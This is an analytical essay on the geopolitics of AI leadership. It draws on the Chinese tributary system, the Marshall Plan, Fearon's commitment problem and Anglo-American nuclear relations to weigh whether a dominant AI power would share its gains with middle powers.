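*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that states fail to agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI. If an agreement that preserved everyone's independence had a 20 percent chance of success, and its supporters could fall back on a wager on a patron with a 16 percent chance, their overall odds would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or about 33 percent. This holds only if the patron would not punish allies for trying to stop a race it hoped to win.

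## Asian neighbours under a Chinese-led AI order

A country that planned for an American victory in AI might face a Chinese one instead. China's neighbours have lived beside a dominant China before. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties, Korea, Vietnam and several smaller states acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior but mostly governed themselves. Historians call this the *tributary system*. Some writers see it as a model for the region's future, but Perdue (2015) rejects this view as a myth in *The Tenacious Tributary System*.

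### How the system worked

A new king asked the emperor for *investiture*, formal recognition that came with an official seal and helped him against rivals at home. He then sent missions to the Chinese capital with gifts of local produce. The envoys performed the kotow (three kneelings and nine prostrations), and the emperor gave them gifts in return. Merchants who travelled with them could trade.

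The classic account is Fairbank and Têng's *On The Ch'ing Tributary System* (1941). They cite the historian T. F. Tsiang, who noted that the emperor's gifts were usually worth more than the tribute. China's rulers cared most about submission and the foreigners about trade, so both sides could be satisfied. Some Central Asian merchants even forged letters from kings and posed as ambassadors. But Fairbank and Têng thought it too simple to conclude that China just bought its neighbours' obedience.

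The tributary relationship also covered routine matters. In *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, Chen (2020) describes joint Chinese and Korean trials for cross-border crimes and rules for sending shipwrecked sailors home. Chen, a historian at Shandong University, argues that the imperial court rarely interfered in its tributaries' internal affairs.

### Why China mostly left its neighbours alone

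The political scientist David Kang argues that this hierarchy kept the peace. He writes in *East Asian International Relations* that the smaller states accepted a lower rank and in return had "substantial freedom to conduct their own affairs". China did not aim to expand into neighbours with settled borders. Its border with Korea has followed the Yalu River since 1034.

*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) tests part of this claim using more than 1,200 coded entries from Vietnamese court annals for 1365 to 1789. Vietnam was at war with another state in only 27 of those years, about 7 percent, and its rulers worried much more about rebels and their southern and western neighbours than about China. But Vietnam was in a hierarchical relationship with China for the whole period, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that without a period of equality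 for comparison, they cannot show that hierarchy caused the peace.

Victoria Hui argues instead, in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (2017), that China left Vietnam and Korea alone because invading them had gone so badly. The first Ming emperor promised not to interfere in Vietnam if it accepted tributary status. His son Yongle invaded in 1406, after a usurper took the throne there, and annexed the country the next year. Vietnamese guerrillas wore the occupiers down for two decades until the Ming withdrew all 86,000 of their troops. The victorious rebel leader, Le Loi, then sent a tribute mission to Beijing, which let the Ming accept the outcome without admitting defeat. The Qing invaded Vietnam in 1788 and also lost.

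Hui also objects to how Kang counts wars. Kang leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637 because he classes the Manchus of that time as nomads, although they later ruled China as the Qing. The Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told Henry Kissinger in 1971 that China used to have "an expansionist tradition".

Other critics doubt that there was a system at all. Perdue describes a mixture of trade, force, diplomacy and ritual, which China's neighbours interpreted in their own ways. *The Strange Journey of the Tributary System* points out that the Mongols and Tibetans had different rules for dealing with other peoples. Smith (2013) replies in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System* that such criticism has led scholars to ignore much of Fairbank's valuable research.

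For a country facing a decisive Chinese AI lead, the disagreement between Kang and Hui over why China held back from conquering its neighbours matters most. If China held back because its neighbours accepted its higher rank and it wanted little else from them, they could hope for similar treatment again. But if conquest was too difficult, an AI lead that made conquest or coercion easy would remove the reason for restraint.

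### Korea and Ryukyu

Korea's history offers evidence for both views. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea with more than 160,000 troops, intending to conquer China next. The Ming eventually sent more than 100,000 soldiers to help the Koreans. When Japan demanded four Korean provinces as a condition of peace, the Ming refused, and they took their army home soon after the Japanese left in 1598. Korea's deference had brought it protection, though the Ming were also defending themselves.

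The Qing behaved very differently in the 1880s, when Japan and the Western powers were competing for influence in Korea. China sent troops to Seoul during a mutiny in 1882 and obtained trading privileges for its merchants. Its garrison crushed a Japanese-backed coup in 1884. From 1885 its representative, Yuan Shikai, interfered constantly in Korean politics and tried to stop Korea from sending its own envoy to Washington. *Tradition, Treaties, and Trade* (Larsen, 2011) compares Qing conduct with that of other imperial powers of the time and lists the tools the Qing used, including telegraphs, steamships and gunboats.

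Chen treats Yuan's posting as an unusual exception, but it came after Korea had been a Qing tributary for almost 250 years. Korea's deference did not stop China from becoming more intrusive when China had a rival to fear and new technology for controlling events at a distance. A Chinese government with a decisive AI lead would have much better technology, and perhaps less to fear from rivals.

The kingdom of Ryukyu, in what is now Okinawa, managed for a long time to serve both China and the Japanese domain of Satsuma. Satsuma conquered the kingdom in 1609 but left its king in place, because Satsuma profited from Ryukyu's access to China. *Ryukyu/Okinawa, From Disposal to Resistance* calls this a "dual vassalage", in which the kingdom formally remained a Chinese tributary while Satsuma secretly kept tight control of it. *The Elements of Concealment in Ryukyuan Diplomacy between Japan and China*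 (Watanabe, 2017) examines how the Ryukyuans hid Satsuma's control from Chinese visitors.

The arrangement ended in 1879, when Japan annexed Ryukyu. The Qing protested and asked the former American president Ulysses S. Grant to mediate, but they were too weak to stop the annexation.

### What China offers now

China's public offer on AI is generous in tone. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

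On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. President Xi Jinping presented it the next day as an answer to the call of the "Global South" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, said every nation needed "a seat at the table". Xinhua says the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but doesn't mention any duty on China to supply anyone with models or chips.

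Chinese companies supply AI models, many of them with open weights. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Once a country has downloaded such a model, Beijing cannot take it back, a guarantee that America's partners did not have with Fable 5. Users can also retrain a model to remove some of the censorship that Chinese law requires. But a downloaded model loses value as better ones are developed, and China could decline to release its next one abroad.

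China would have more reason to stop releasing open models if it were ahead. Open models help Chinese companies gain users while they are behind, and help Beijing gain friends. In *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Beijing has to court other countries because it is trying to build a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. A China with a decisive lead would need a coalition much less.

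### How China has applied pressure

China has also punished neighbours that defied it. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, to Japan then largely stopped for about two months. Beijing denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain, but it invested in an Australian mine and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade.

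China put pressure on South Korea after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar, Beijing said, could see into China. Citing fire safety, Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets in China run by Lotte, which had provided the THAAD site. China also stopped group tours, and Chinese visits to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017. South Korea kept its THAAD battery, but in October 2017 its government said it had no plans to add more, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with the US and Japan.

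In both cases China got part of what it wanted, and many people in the target country came to distrust it. Japan could find other mines and South Korea other tourists, but neither could easily replace an AI model that ran its factories and was years ahead of any other. China's rare earth controls in 2025, which threatened factories in the US and Europe, give some idea of what stronger leverage can do. That autumn Washington agreed to a trade truce in which both sides eased restrictions.

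### What six neighbours might face

If China gained a decisive lead and behaved like the Ming dynasty at its most restrained, its neighbours would defer to it on foreign policy and in return govern themselves and get access to AI. The requests in the table are guesses based on what Beijing already wants.

| State | Position now | What China might ask for | Main obstacle to such a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
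| Japan | American ally, founder member of Pax Silica | The Senkaku Islands, fewer American bases | Public hostility, and a history of refusing Chinese rank |
| South Korea | American ally, founder member of Pax Silica | Removal of THAAD and eventually of American troops | Fear of North Korea |
| Taiwan | Self-governing, with American arms but no formal alliance | Unification | China does not accept it as a separate state |
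| Vietnam | No alliances, ties with both powers | Its claims in the South China Sea | The sea dispute, and memories of China's 1979 invasion |
| Singapore | Founder member of Pax Silica, hosts American ships and aircraft | An end to American military access | Reliance on trade with both sides |
| Kazakhstan | Member of both Pax Silica and WAICO | Minerals, electricity and a break with Pax Silica | Russian influence and American investment |

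Vietnam fits the old tributary pattern best. Its defence policy already rules out military alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another, which meets one of China's main concerns without conceding any territory. Le Loi took a similar approach in 1427, but from a position of strength, because he had just defeated a Ming army.

Taiwan fits the tributary model worst. The Qing governed it as part of their empire, so it was never a tributary, and Beijing regards its autonomy as an internal Chinese matter. Earlier Chinese white papers promised not to send troops or officials to govern Taiwan after unification, but the 2022 version dropped this promise. Beijing made Hong Kong a similar promise of autonomy for fifty years from 1997, but imposed a national security law on it in 2020.

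Japan had left the tributary system by the end of the sixteenth century and would probably find deference hardest to accept. South Korea needs somebody to restrain North Korea, and China could offer to do that, which might make a bargain easier for Seoul than for Tokyo.

Singapore and Kazakhstan are trying to avoid choosing between the United States and China. In 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. It has an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was still in a "very precarious spot". The pressure on Kazakhstan to choose is coming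 from Washington, where the State Department has said that a country cannot be a trusted Pax Silica partner while taking a substantive part in rival initiatives.

### Where the analogy fails

Kang himself writes that the tribute system is "gone, never to return". Korean and Vietnamese elites once wrote in Chinese and modelled their governments on China's, so they could acknowledge its emperor without much loss of pride. Few people in Asia now see China as the centre of civilisation, and an elected leader in Seoul or Tokyo who publicly accepted a lower rank would probably lose office. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong is more hopeful, and predicts that Confucian benevolence will "make international society more civilized". Hui's *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism* quotes and criticises this passage.

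China also wants different things from its neighbours now. The Ming and Qing had largely settled their land borders with Korea and Vietnam, whereas today's government claims islands and waters that Japan and Vietnam claim too. It also cares more about what foreigners say. In 2020, during a trade dispute with Australia, the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, including critical news coverage and government funding for a think tank. A neighbour that wanted Chinese AI might have to censor itself much as Finland did.

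The largest difference from the Ming period is supervision. A Ming emperor learned about Vietnam from envoys who travelled for months, and he had few ways to check what they told him. If Vietnamese ministries, banks and telephone networks all ran on Chinese AI, Beijing could monitor policy as officials drafted it. A 2017 Chinese law already requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A model that Vietnam ran on its own computers would be safer, which is a good reason to prefer models with open weights.

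### Chinese and American incentives

If the United States led instead, it would also be tempted to make demands, though different ones. It claims no territory from Japan or Vietnam and is an ocean away from both. American voters, courts and newspapers can restrain a president, but foreigners cannot be sure that they will. China officially opposes interfering in how other countries govern themselves, which Vietnam's communist leaders may prefer to American views on democracy. That principle would do little to reassure Taiwan, because China claims the island as its own territory.

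China and the United States also differ in who controls the technology. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, even though the party's interests and theirs sometimes differ. American companies have more independent power, and he warns that they could cut off weaker states over a dispute about taxes or content rules. An Asian government relying on American AI might therefore have to satisfy both the US government and the companies, but it could also hope that one would restrain the other.

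Neither China nor the United States can bind its next leader to its promises. The Yongle Emperor overturned his father's policy against invading Vietnam, and a new American president can reverse a predecessor's commitment to an alliance.

### How likely a decisive Chinese lead is

Most analysts consider a decisive Chinese lead less likely than an American one. Segal expects the US to keep leading if its government works well with its AI companies. Chinese companies have received less computing power than American ones since 2022, and by Epoch AI's figures they would have to use it about seven times as efficiently to make up the difference.

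China's chances are better if the race is long. It has far more factories than the US, so it could gain if robots and electricity became the main limits on growth. It could also steal an American model, find a better algorithm, or catch up while American companies paused. A war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips to the US, although it would hurt China too. These possibilities don't support a precise probability, but together with China's shortage of chips, they suggest its chances are well below even.

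China's neighbours could come to defer to it even without a decisive Chinese lead in AI. If the US stopped protecting Japan and South Korea, because it had settled its disputes with Beijing or lost interest in Asia, China would be by far the strongest state in the region just by keeping pace with the US in AI. Japan and South Korea would then have to choose between acquiring nuclear weapons and negotiating terms with China.

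## The Marshall Plan and American hegemony as a precedent for sharing

The American protection that Japan and South Korea might lose dates from the decade after 1945, when the United States dominated the world economy more than it ever has since. By most estimates, it produced between a third and a half of the world's output at the end of the war. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Yet it helped pay for the recovery of countries that would soon compete with its own industries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, which it had just fought. This is probably the best precedent for hoping that the winner of an AI race will be generous.

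### What the United States gave

Secretary of State George Marshall proposed the Marshall Plan, formally the European Recovery Program, in June 1947. It began in April 1948 and ended between late 1951 and June 1952, depending on how one counts the military aid programme that absorbed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, 16 countries received about $13.3 billion ($143 billion in 2017 prices), more than 90 percent of it in grants. Nicholas Crafts's *The Marshall Plan* (2011) puts the annual cost at a little over 1 percent of American output, a share that would be about $300 billion a year today. Recipients got aid worth about 2 percent of their own output on average.

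The table shows the six largest recipients after Greece's special case is set aside.

Greece received $707 million, but it was fighting a civil war and also got separate American military aid. The dollar figures are from the Congressional Research Service, and the shares are from Crafts, who covers a slightly shorter period.

| Recipient | Aid, $ million | Average share of its output per year |
|---|---|---|
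| Britain | 3,190 | 1.8% |
| France | 2,714 | 2.2% |
| Italy | 1,509 | 2.3% |
| West Germany | 1,391 | 1.5% |
| Netherlands | 1,084 | 4.0% |
| Austria | 678 | 5.7% |

A new American agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), ran the programme under Paul Hoffman, the president of a car company. Each year the recipients sent their plans to their own body, the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which recommended to the ECA how to divide the money.

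Each country signed a treaty with the US in which it promised to stabilise its currency, lower trade barriers and treat West German goods as favourably as anyone else's. It also had to match the grants with its own currency in a "counterpart fund", which it could spend only with the ECA's approval. Britain used 97 percent of its fund to pay off government debt. It also kept nationalising industries, and Crafts reports that the US made no serious attempt to dissuade it. Smaller recipients had less freedom. The ECA withheld aid from Greece in 1950 to force policy changes, and the threat of losing aid helped push the Netherlands to give up Indonesia in 1949.

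The US also shared industrial technology. By the end of 1949 the ECA had authorised more than $167 million for European steel mills, most of which used a more advanced process that had been rare in Europe. More than 6,000 European managers, technicians and workers visited the US to study its production methods. But the US did not share the bomb, and in 1946 it ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to develop it. Frontier AI would be useful in both factories and weapons, so a leading state could share it, as the US shared steelmaking technology, or withhold it, as the US withheld the bomb.

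### What the aid achieved

Output in the recipient countries rose by about a third during the plan, but the aid can explain only a little of this. Crafts calculates that even if a country had invested all its aid, its growth would have risen by at most 0.35 percentage points a year. Investment would have risen by 2 percent of output. The country's stock of machines and buildings was worth about twice its annual output, so that stock would have grown 1 percentage point a year faster, and an extra 1 percent of capital usually adds about 0.35 percent to output. A statistical study by Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan found an effect of 0.3 points a year, or little more than 1 percent of output over four years.

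The historian Alan Milward used similar reasoning to argue that the plan was not decisive. He attributes the recovery partly to institutions that Western Europe created for itself (Milward [1984] 2005).

Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen replied that the plan worked mainly by changing policy, because the aid made it less painful for governments to balance their budgets, control inflation and open their markets. The best evidence for this is probably the European Payments Union, which the US helped to set up with $350 million. Before it existed, a country could not use a trade surplus with one neighbour to pay for a deficit with another, which held trade back. By 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts thinks these indirect effects were probably larger than the direct ones, but points out that countries could have opened up without the plan. Spain, which was excluded,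 did so in 1959.

Aid on the scale of the Marshall Plan, 2 percent of output for four years, would be modest help to a middle power that depends on foreign AI. In Wossnig's simulation, a country like Britain eventually pays about 13 percent of its output every year in licence fees. The steel mills and new trade rules were worth more to Europe in the long run than the money, because Europe kept them after the aid ended, whereas a middle power would have access to a model like Fable 5 only as long as the US allowed it.

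### Why a dominant state might bind itself

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) offers a theory of why a dominant state might restrain itself out of self-interest. He argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It can do this by joining institutions, such as NATO, that restrict how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader.

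A leader has more reason to accept a shared order if it expects its advantage to fade. Suppose domination is worth 10 a year to the leader while it is on top and nothing afterwards, and a shared order is worth 6 a year whether or not it stays on top. Over 50 years, sharing is worth 300, while domination is worth 200 if the leader stays on top for 20 years and 500 if it stays on top for all 50. A state that believed its AI lead was permanent would therefore lose the main selfish reason to limit its own power.

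Ikenberry argues that greater inequality makes such bargains easier, because the leader has more to offer and the others are more eager for protection. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly, since foreigners can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. But the Cold War gave America's allies another reason to cooperate, so he relies heavily on evidence from after it ended, in the 1990s, when the US led its nearest rival by more than any state had in three centuries and its alliances survived.

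Randall Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions bind the strongest state in this way. If such a state can break a rule without consequences, the rule holds only while the state chooses to obey it. American conduct after the First World War also suggests that powerful states do not automatically restrain themselves. The US was already the largest economy, but the Senate rejected the League of Nations, and the US government pressed its wartime allies to repay their loans. Ikenberry blames this mostly on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities.

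The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argues in *Empire by Invitation* (1986) that American influence expanded more strikingly than Soviet influence after 1945, and that Western Europeans had often invited it. Britain, for example, pushed hard for the alliance that became NATO. The Europeans could get fairly good terms because the US wanted them on its side. Dobson and Marsh add that after 1950 the US could not topple inconvenient leaders in Western Europe or decide outcomes there with economic aid. A state with a decisive AI lead might well be able to do both.

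### Which American motives would remain

Historians disagree about whether the plan was mainly a way to revive Europe's economy or to contain the Soviet Union, as The American Interest (2018) notes. But Crafts calls congressional support for it inconceivable without the Cold War, and the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 ensured a large majority. Fear of communism also changed American policy in Germany, where the occupation authorities had orders until July 1947 to do little to rebuild the economy. An AI leader would have a similar motive to help other countries while China or the US could still catch up with it. After that, the leader might still pay other countries to help prevent terrorists or rogue states from building dangerous AI, but it could also force them to help.

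American exporters needed customers as well. Western Europe's deficit in gold and dollars was over $8 billion in 1947, so it could not have kept buying American goods for long without help. Recipients spent about 70 percent of their ECA dollars in the US. AI companies also want foreign customers, and they would probably lobby for access to them. But if the leading state outgrew the rest of the world as Davidson describes, those customers would matter very little. If chips were scarce, serving them would also mean turning away domestic customers.

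The Marshall Plan at first faced political obstacles at home. President Truman, a Democrat, needed the votes of a Republican Congress in an election year, and one critic called the aid "money down a rat hole". Cabinet members toured the country to promote the plan, and a committee of more than 300 prominent citizens lobbied for it. Congress also required American ships to carry half the goods. The Senate approved the plan by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74. To share AI profits abroad, a future president would have to persuade voters who had lost their jobs to AI and might reasonably want the money spent on them first. A small group that ruled without voters could share the profits without their consent, but nobody could press it to do so.

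Conviction is the hardest motive to measure, but acting on it would cost a much richer leader far less. If the leader's income were 100 times the follower's, as in Sytsma's extreme cases, a programme that took the same share of the leader's income as the Marshall Plan took of America's would double the follower's income. Greater wealth has not yet made the US more generous. It gave only about 0.2 percent of its income in foreign aid in 2024, before deep cuts. Even that share would raise the follower's income by a fifth, so weak goodwill could make other countries much richer, although they could not compel the leader to keep giving if the goodwill ended.

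### Suez and the end of dollar convertibility

The US sometimes used its economic power against allies it had helped. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower opposed the attack. When investors began selling the pound, the US blocked Britain's access to emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund and delayed help with oil supplies. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days. About a month after the attack began, it agreed to withdraw its troops and then received the loans.

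In the 1956 Suez crisis, the US quickly made Britain, a nuclear-armed ally, abandon a policy its government considered vital, without threatening force. Britain was attacking another country, so this was not simply bullying. Withholding AI from a country whose banks and factories ran on it could work the same way.

In 1971 the US broke a promise at the centre of the post-war economic order. Under the Bretton Woods system, foreign governments could exchange their dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 they held far more dollars than the US had gold to cover. On 15 August President Nixon suspended this exchange and put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, without consulting US allies. He lifted the surcharge in December, after Japan, West Germany and others had agreed to raise the value of their currencies.

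Nixon's suspension of the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 supports Schweller's doubts, since the United States kept the commitment only until it became expensive. But NATO and most of the trading system survived, which supports Ikenberry. A leading state could likewise keep an AI access agreement for twenty years and then abruptly suspend it. That could leave allies worse off than in 1971, when they could still use the dollars they held.

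### The precedent in writing about AI

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the early atomic age, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the US could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion of AI progress, also thinks the US probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it.

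But the US had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, so it did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a state that had one would behave. Another comment in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence. That reluctance would protect other countries less from a state that led in AI, which might be able to coerce them without killing anyone.

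The blog post *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn't Building the Bomb* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who calls America's help in rebuilding Europe and Japan "almost unprecedented". The post argues that AI will soon give "a handful of people" a greater advantage than the nuclear monopoly did, and it treats the reconstruction as a reason to want America to hold that power. But the Marshall Plan came from an elected government that had to win over Congress, so it is poor evidence about what a handful of people would do.

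In the discussion of *Pause at least after unipolarity*, one contributor expects AI to give the winner of the AI race a firmer monopoly on force than the US had in 2000. The contributor hopes the winner would still respect other countries' sovereignty, except over military matters and building more powerful AI. Those terms would be somewhat stricter than those Western Europe got, since Britain and France were free to build their own nuclear weapons.

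### When the precedent would carry over

The Marshall Foundation's *An Unusable Marshall Plan* (2014) credits the plan's success to good fortune and favourable conditions as well as planning. Crafts stresses that Western Europe could use the aid well because it had capable governments, skilled workers and long experience of markets. Today's middle powers, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, already meet that condition.

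The other conditions depend on the leading state. It would need a reason to want other countries to be strong, and the most reliable reason is a serious rival. The precedent therefore applies much better to a close race between the US and China than to the period after one of them has won. The leading state would also have to doubt that its lead was permanent, or have joined institutions that would be hard to leave by the time it became sure. Finally, its leaders would still have to answer to voters, courts and a legislature. On Ikenberry's theory, this makes an American promise more credible than a Chinese one, as long as American democracy survives the race.

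If the leader's rival disappeared, sharing would depend mostly on whether the leader believed it should share. Other countries would be safer if it had already given them things it could not take back, such as chip factories, data centres under their own control and copies of the models. After 1945, the US gave Europe the equivalent of the factories and data centres, but not of the models.

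## Whether promises to share the gains can be believed

A middle power that doesn't yet have its own data centres and copies of the best models has to rely on promises. The leading state and its companies would make these promises while they needed help, but would have to keep them once they no longer needed it.

### The commitment problem

A promise is hard to trust if its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. This is called a *commitment problem*. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes a state that is about to become much stronger than its neighbour. Both might be better off if the rising state could commit to not exploiting its new strength. But the neighbour doesn't believe such a promise, because the stronger state will be able to demand more and the neighbour will have to give way.

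Neither state in Fearon's model is deceitful, and each understands the other's motives perfectly. The neighbour may still start a war, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It is sure to prefer fighting now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what the war would cost the neighbour, and δ is how much a state values next year compared with this one. Everything in dispute is worth 1 a year.

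Suppose δ is 0.9 and an AI breakthrough would raise the US's chance of beating China from 50 to 95 percent. The left side is then 0.355, so China would rather fight now unless its losses from the war exceeded about 35 times the yearly value of what is in dispute. A nuclear war would probably cause losses that large, but a limited strike on data centres might not. If the US already had a 90 percent chance of beating Britain and the breakthrough raised this to 99 percent, the left side would be slightly negative. Britain would then have no reason to fight first and would have to accept whatever terms came later.

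*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes such wars to large, rapid shifts in power, and an intelligence explosion would probably cause such a shift.

A promise to share AI can fail for the same reason without a war. In this invented example, the US needs its allies to sell chipmaking equipment to it and not to China, and promises to share its best AI once it has won the race. The allies' help is worth 25 to the US, and they lose 4 in sales by giving it. If the US later shared its AI, it would lose 10 and the allies would gain 12. By then the US would have replaced most of the allied equipment, so it would lose only 5, in supplies and trust, by breaking the promise.

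| Outcome | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| The allies refuse to help | 0 | 0 |
| The allies help and the US shares | 25 − 10 = 15 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| The allies help and the US breaks its promise | 25 − 5 = 20 | −4 |

After winning, the US does better by breaking its promise to share the gains. If the allies foresee this, they won't help, and the US gets a payoff of 0 instead of 15. The US would therefore gain from being able to bind itself to keep the promise.

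Keeping the promise becomes rational if the leader would lose more than 10 by breaking it, or less than 5 by sharing. Sharing money might meet the second condition, because a much richer leader would hardly miss it. Sharing military AI probably would not, because the leader would give up some of its new power.

With these numbers, helping is worthwhile for the allies if they think the chance that the US will share is greater than one in three.

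### How Britain lost access to the bomb

British scientists did much of the early work on the atomic bomb, and Britain set aside its own project during the war to join the American one. By early 1943 the American project was far ahead, and US officials were sharing less with Britain. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. It required "mutual consent" before either country used the bomb, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

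The agreement was weakest on what would happen after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, a State Department official, quotes its main terms. Scientists would exchange research fully, but the sharing of information about building large plants would be decided case by case. Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the US president considered fair.

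Roosevelt went further in September 1944, when he and Churchill agreed at his Hyde Park home that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and his staff had misfiled the American copy. Military Wiki's *Quebec Agreement*, citing the memoir of an American officer on the bomb project, says that senior US officials learned of the Hyde Park agreement only when Britain sent them its own copy. General Groves, who ran the project, questioned whether it was genuine.

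In November 1945 President Truman signed another memorandum, which promised Britain and Canada "full and effective cooperation". When Prime Minister Attlee asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that those words covered only basic science. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be vulnerable in a war.

Congress then passed the McMahon Act, which took effect on 1 January 1947 and cut off Britain and Canada. The Quebec Agreement turned out to bind only Roosevelt's administration, according to the UK Defence Journal. Congress did not know about the secret agreement when it passed the Act, and the Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later apologised to Churchill.

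Britain still had some leverage, because it and the US had been splitting new uranium ore equally since July 1946. Britain piled up far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada made a new agreement, under which the US got most of the ore and Britain ran its stocks down to what it needed for current work. In return, the US agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, but only as far as US law allowed. Arneson admits that the US shared less than Britain would have liked. The new agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. Britain had little left to trade for better treatment after giving up its spare uranium.

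Britain built an atomic bomb by itself and tested it in October 1952. The US tested its first hydrogen device a month later, so Britain was behind again. Britain began testing hydrogen bombs in 1957.

Cooperation resumed in 1958, when Congress amended the law to allow the US to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and it is still in force.

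American interests had changed more than American views about the old promises. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had made the US much keener on scientific help from its allies. Britain's tests had also shown that it could build hydrogen bombs without American help, so withholding the designs achieved little. Both governments wanted to repair relations after Suez. Military ties helped too, and Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, considers the links between the two air forces particularly important for understanding the period.

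Even then, Britain remained dependent. It cancelled its own Blue Streak missile after spending about £60 million on it and arranged to buy the American Skybolt instead. In 1962 the US decided to cancel Skybolt. According to a record of the talks that December, published by the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Macmillan appealed to the wartime partnership and said he meant the nature of the agreement, not a legal document. He obtained Polaris, the submarine missile that preceded Trident.

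Britain's experience is only one case, but it is discouraging for countries that cannot build frontier AI. Britain took more than eleven years to recover its access, and did so largely by making the weapon itself. A middle power could not do the same with superintelligence, and if AI were improving quickly, even one year without access might be too long.

### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI has made some of the most specific promises about sharing AI, and has since changed several of them. In its charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and says its main duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

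OpenAI (2019) added a rule that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. If a $10 million investment grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $9 billion. OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap, explaining that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AI companies (OpenAI, 2025). This argument is reasonable as long as there are many, but if one company pulls far ahead, the cap will be gone in the situation it was meant for.

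The investor in the example would now keep the whole $10 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation could become very rich, but no foreign government has a claim on its money.

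In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five new principles, including "universal prosperity". They omit the charter's promise to help a rival project, although the charter is still on OpenAI's website. The fifth principle, "adaptability", allows the company to change its positions, and Altman promises to be open about any changes.

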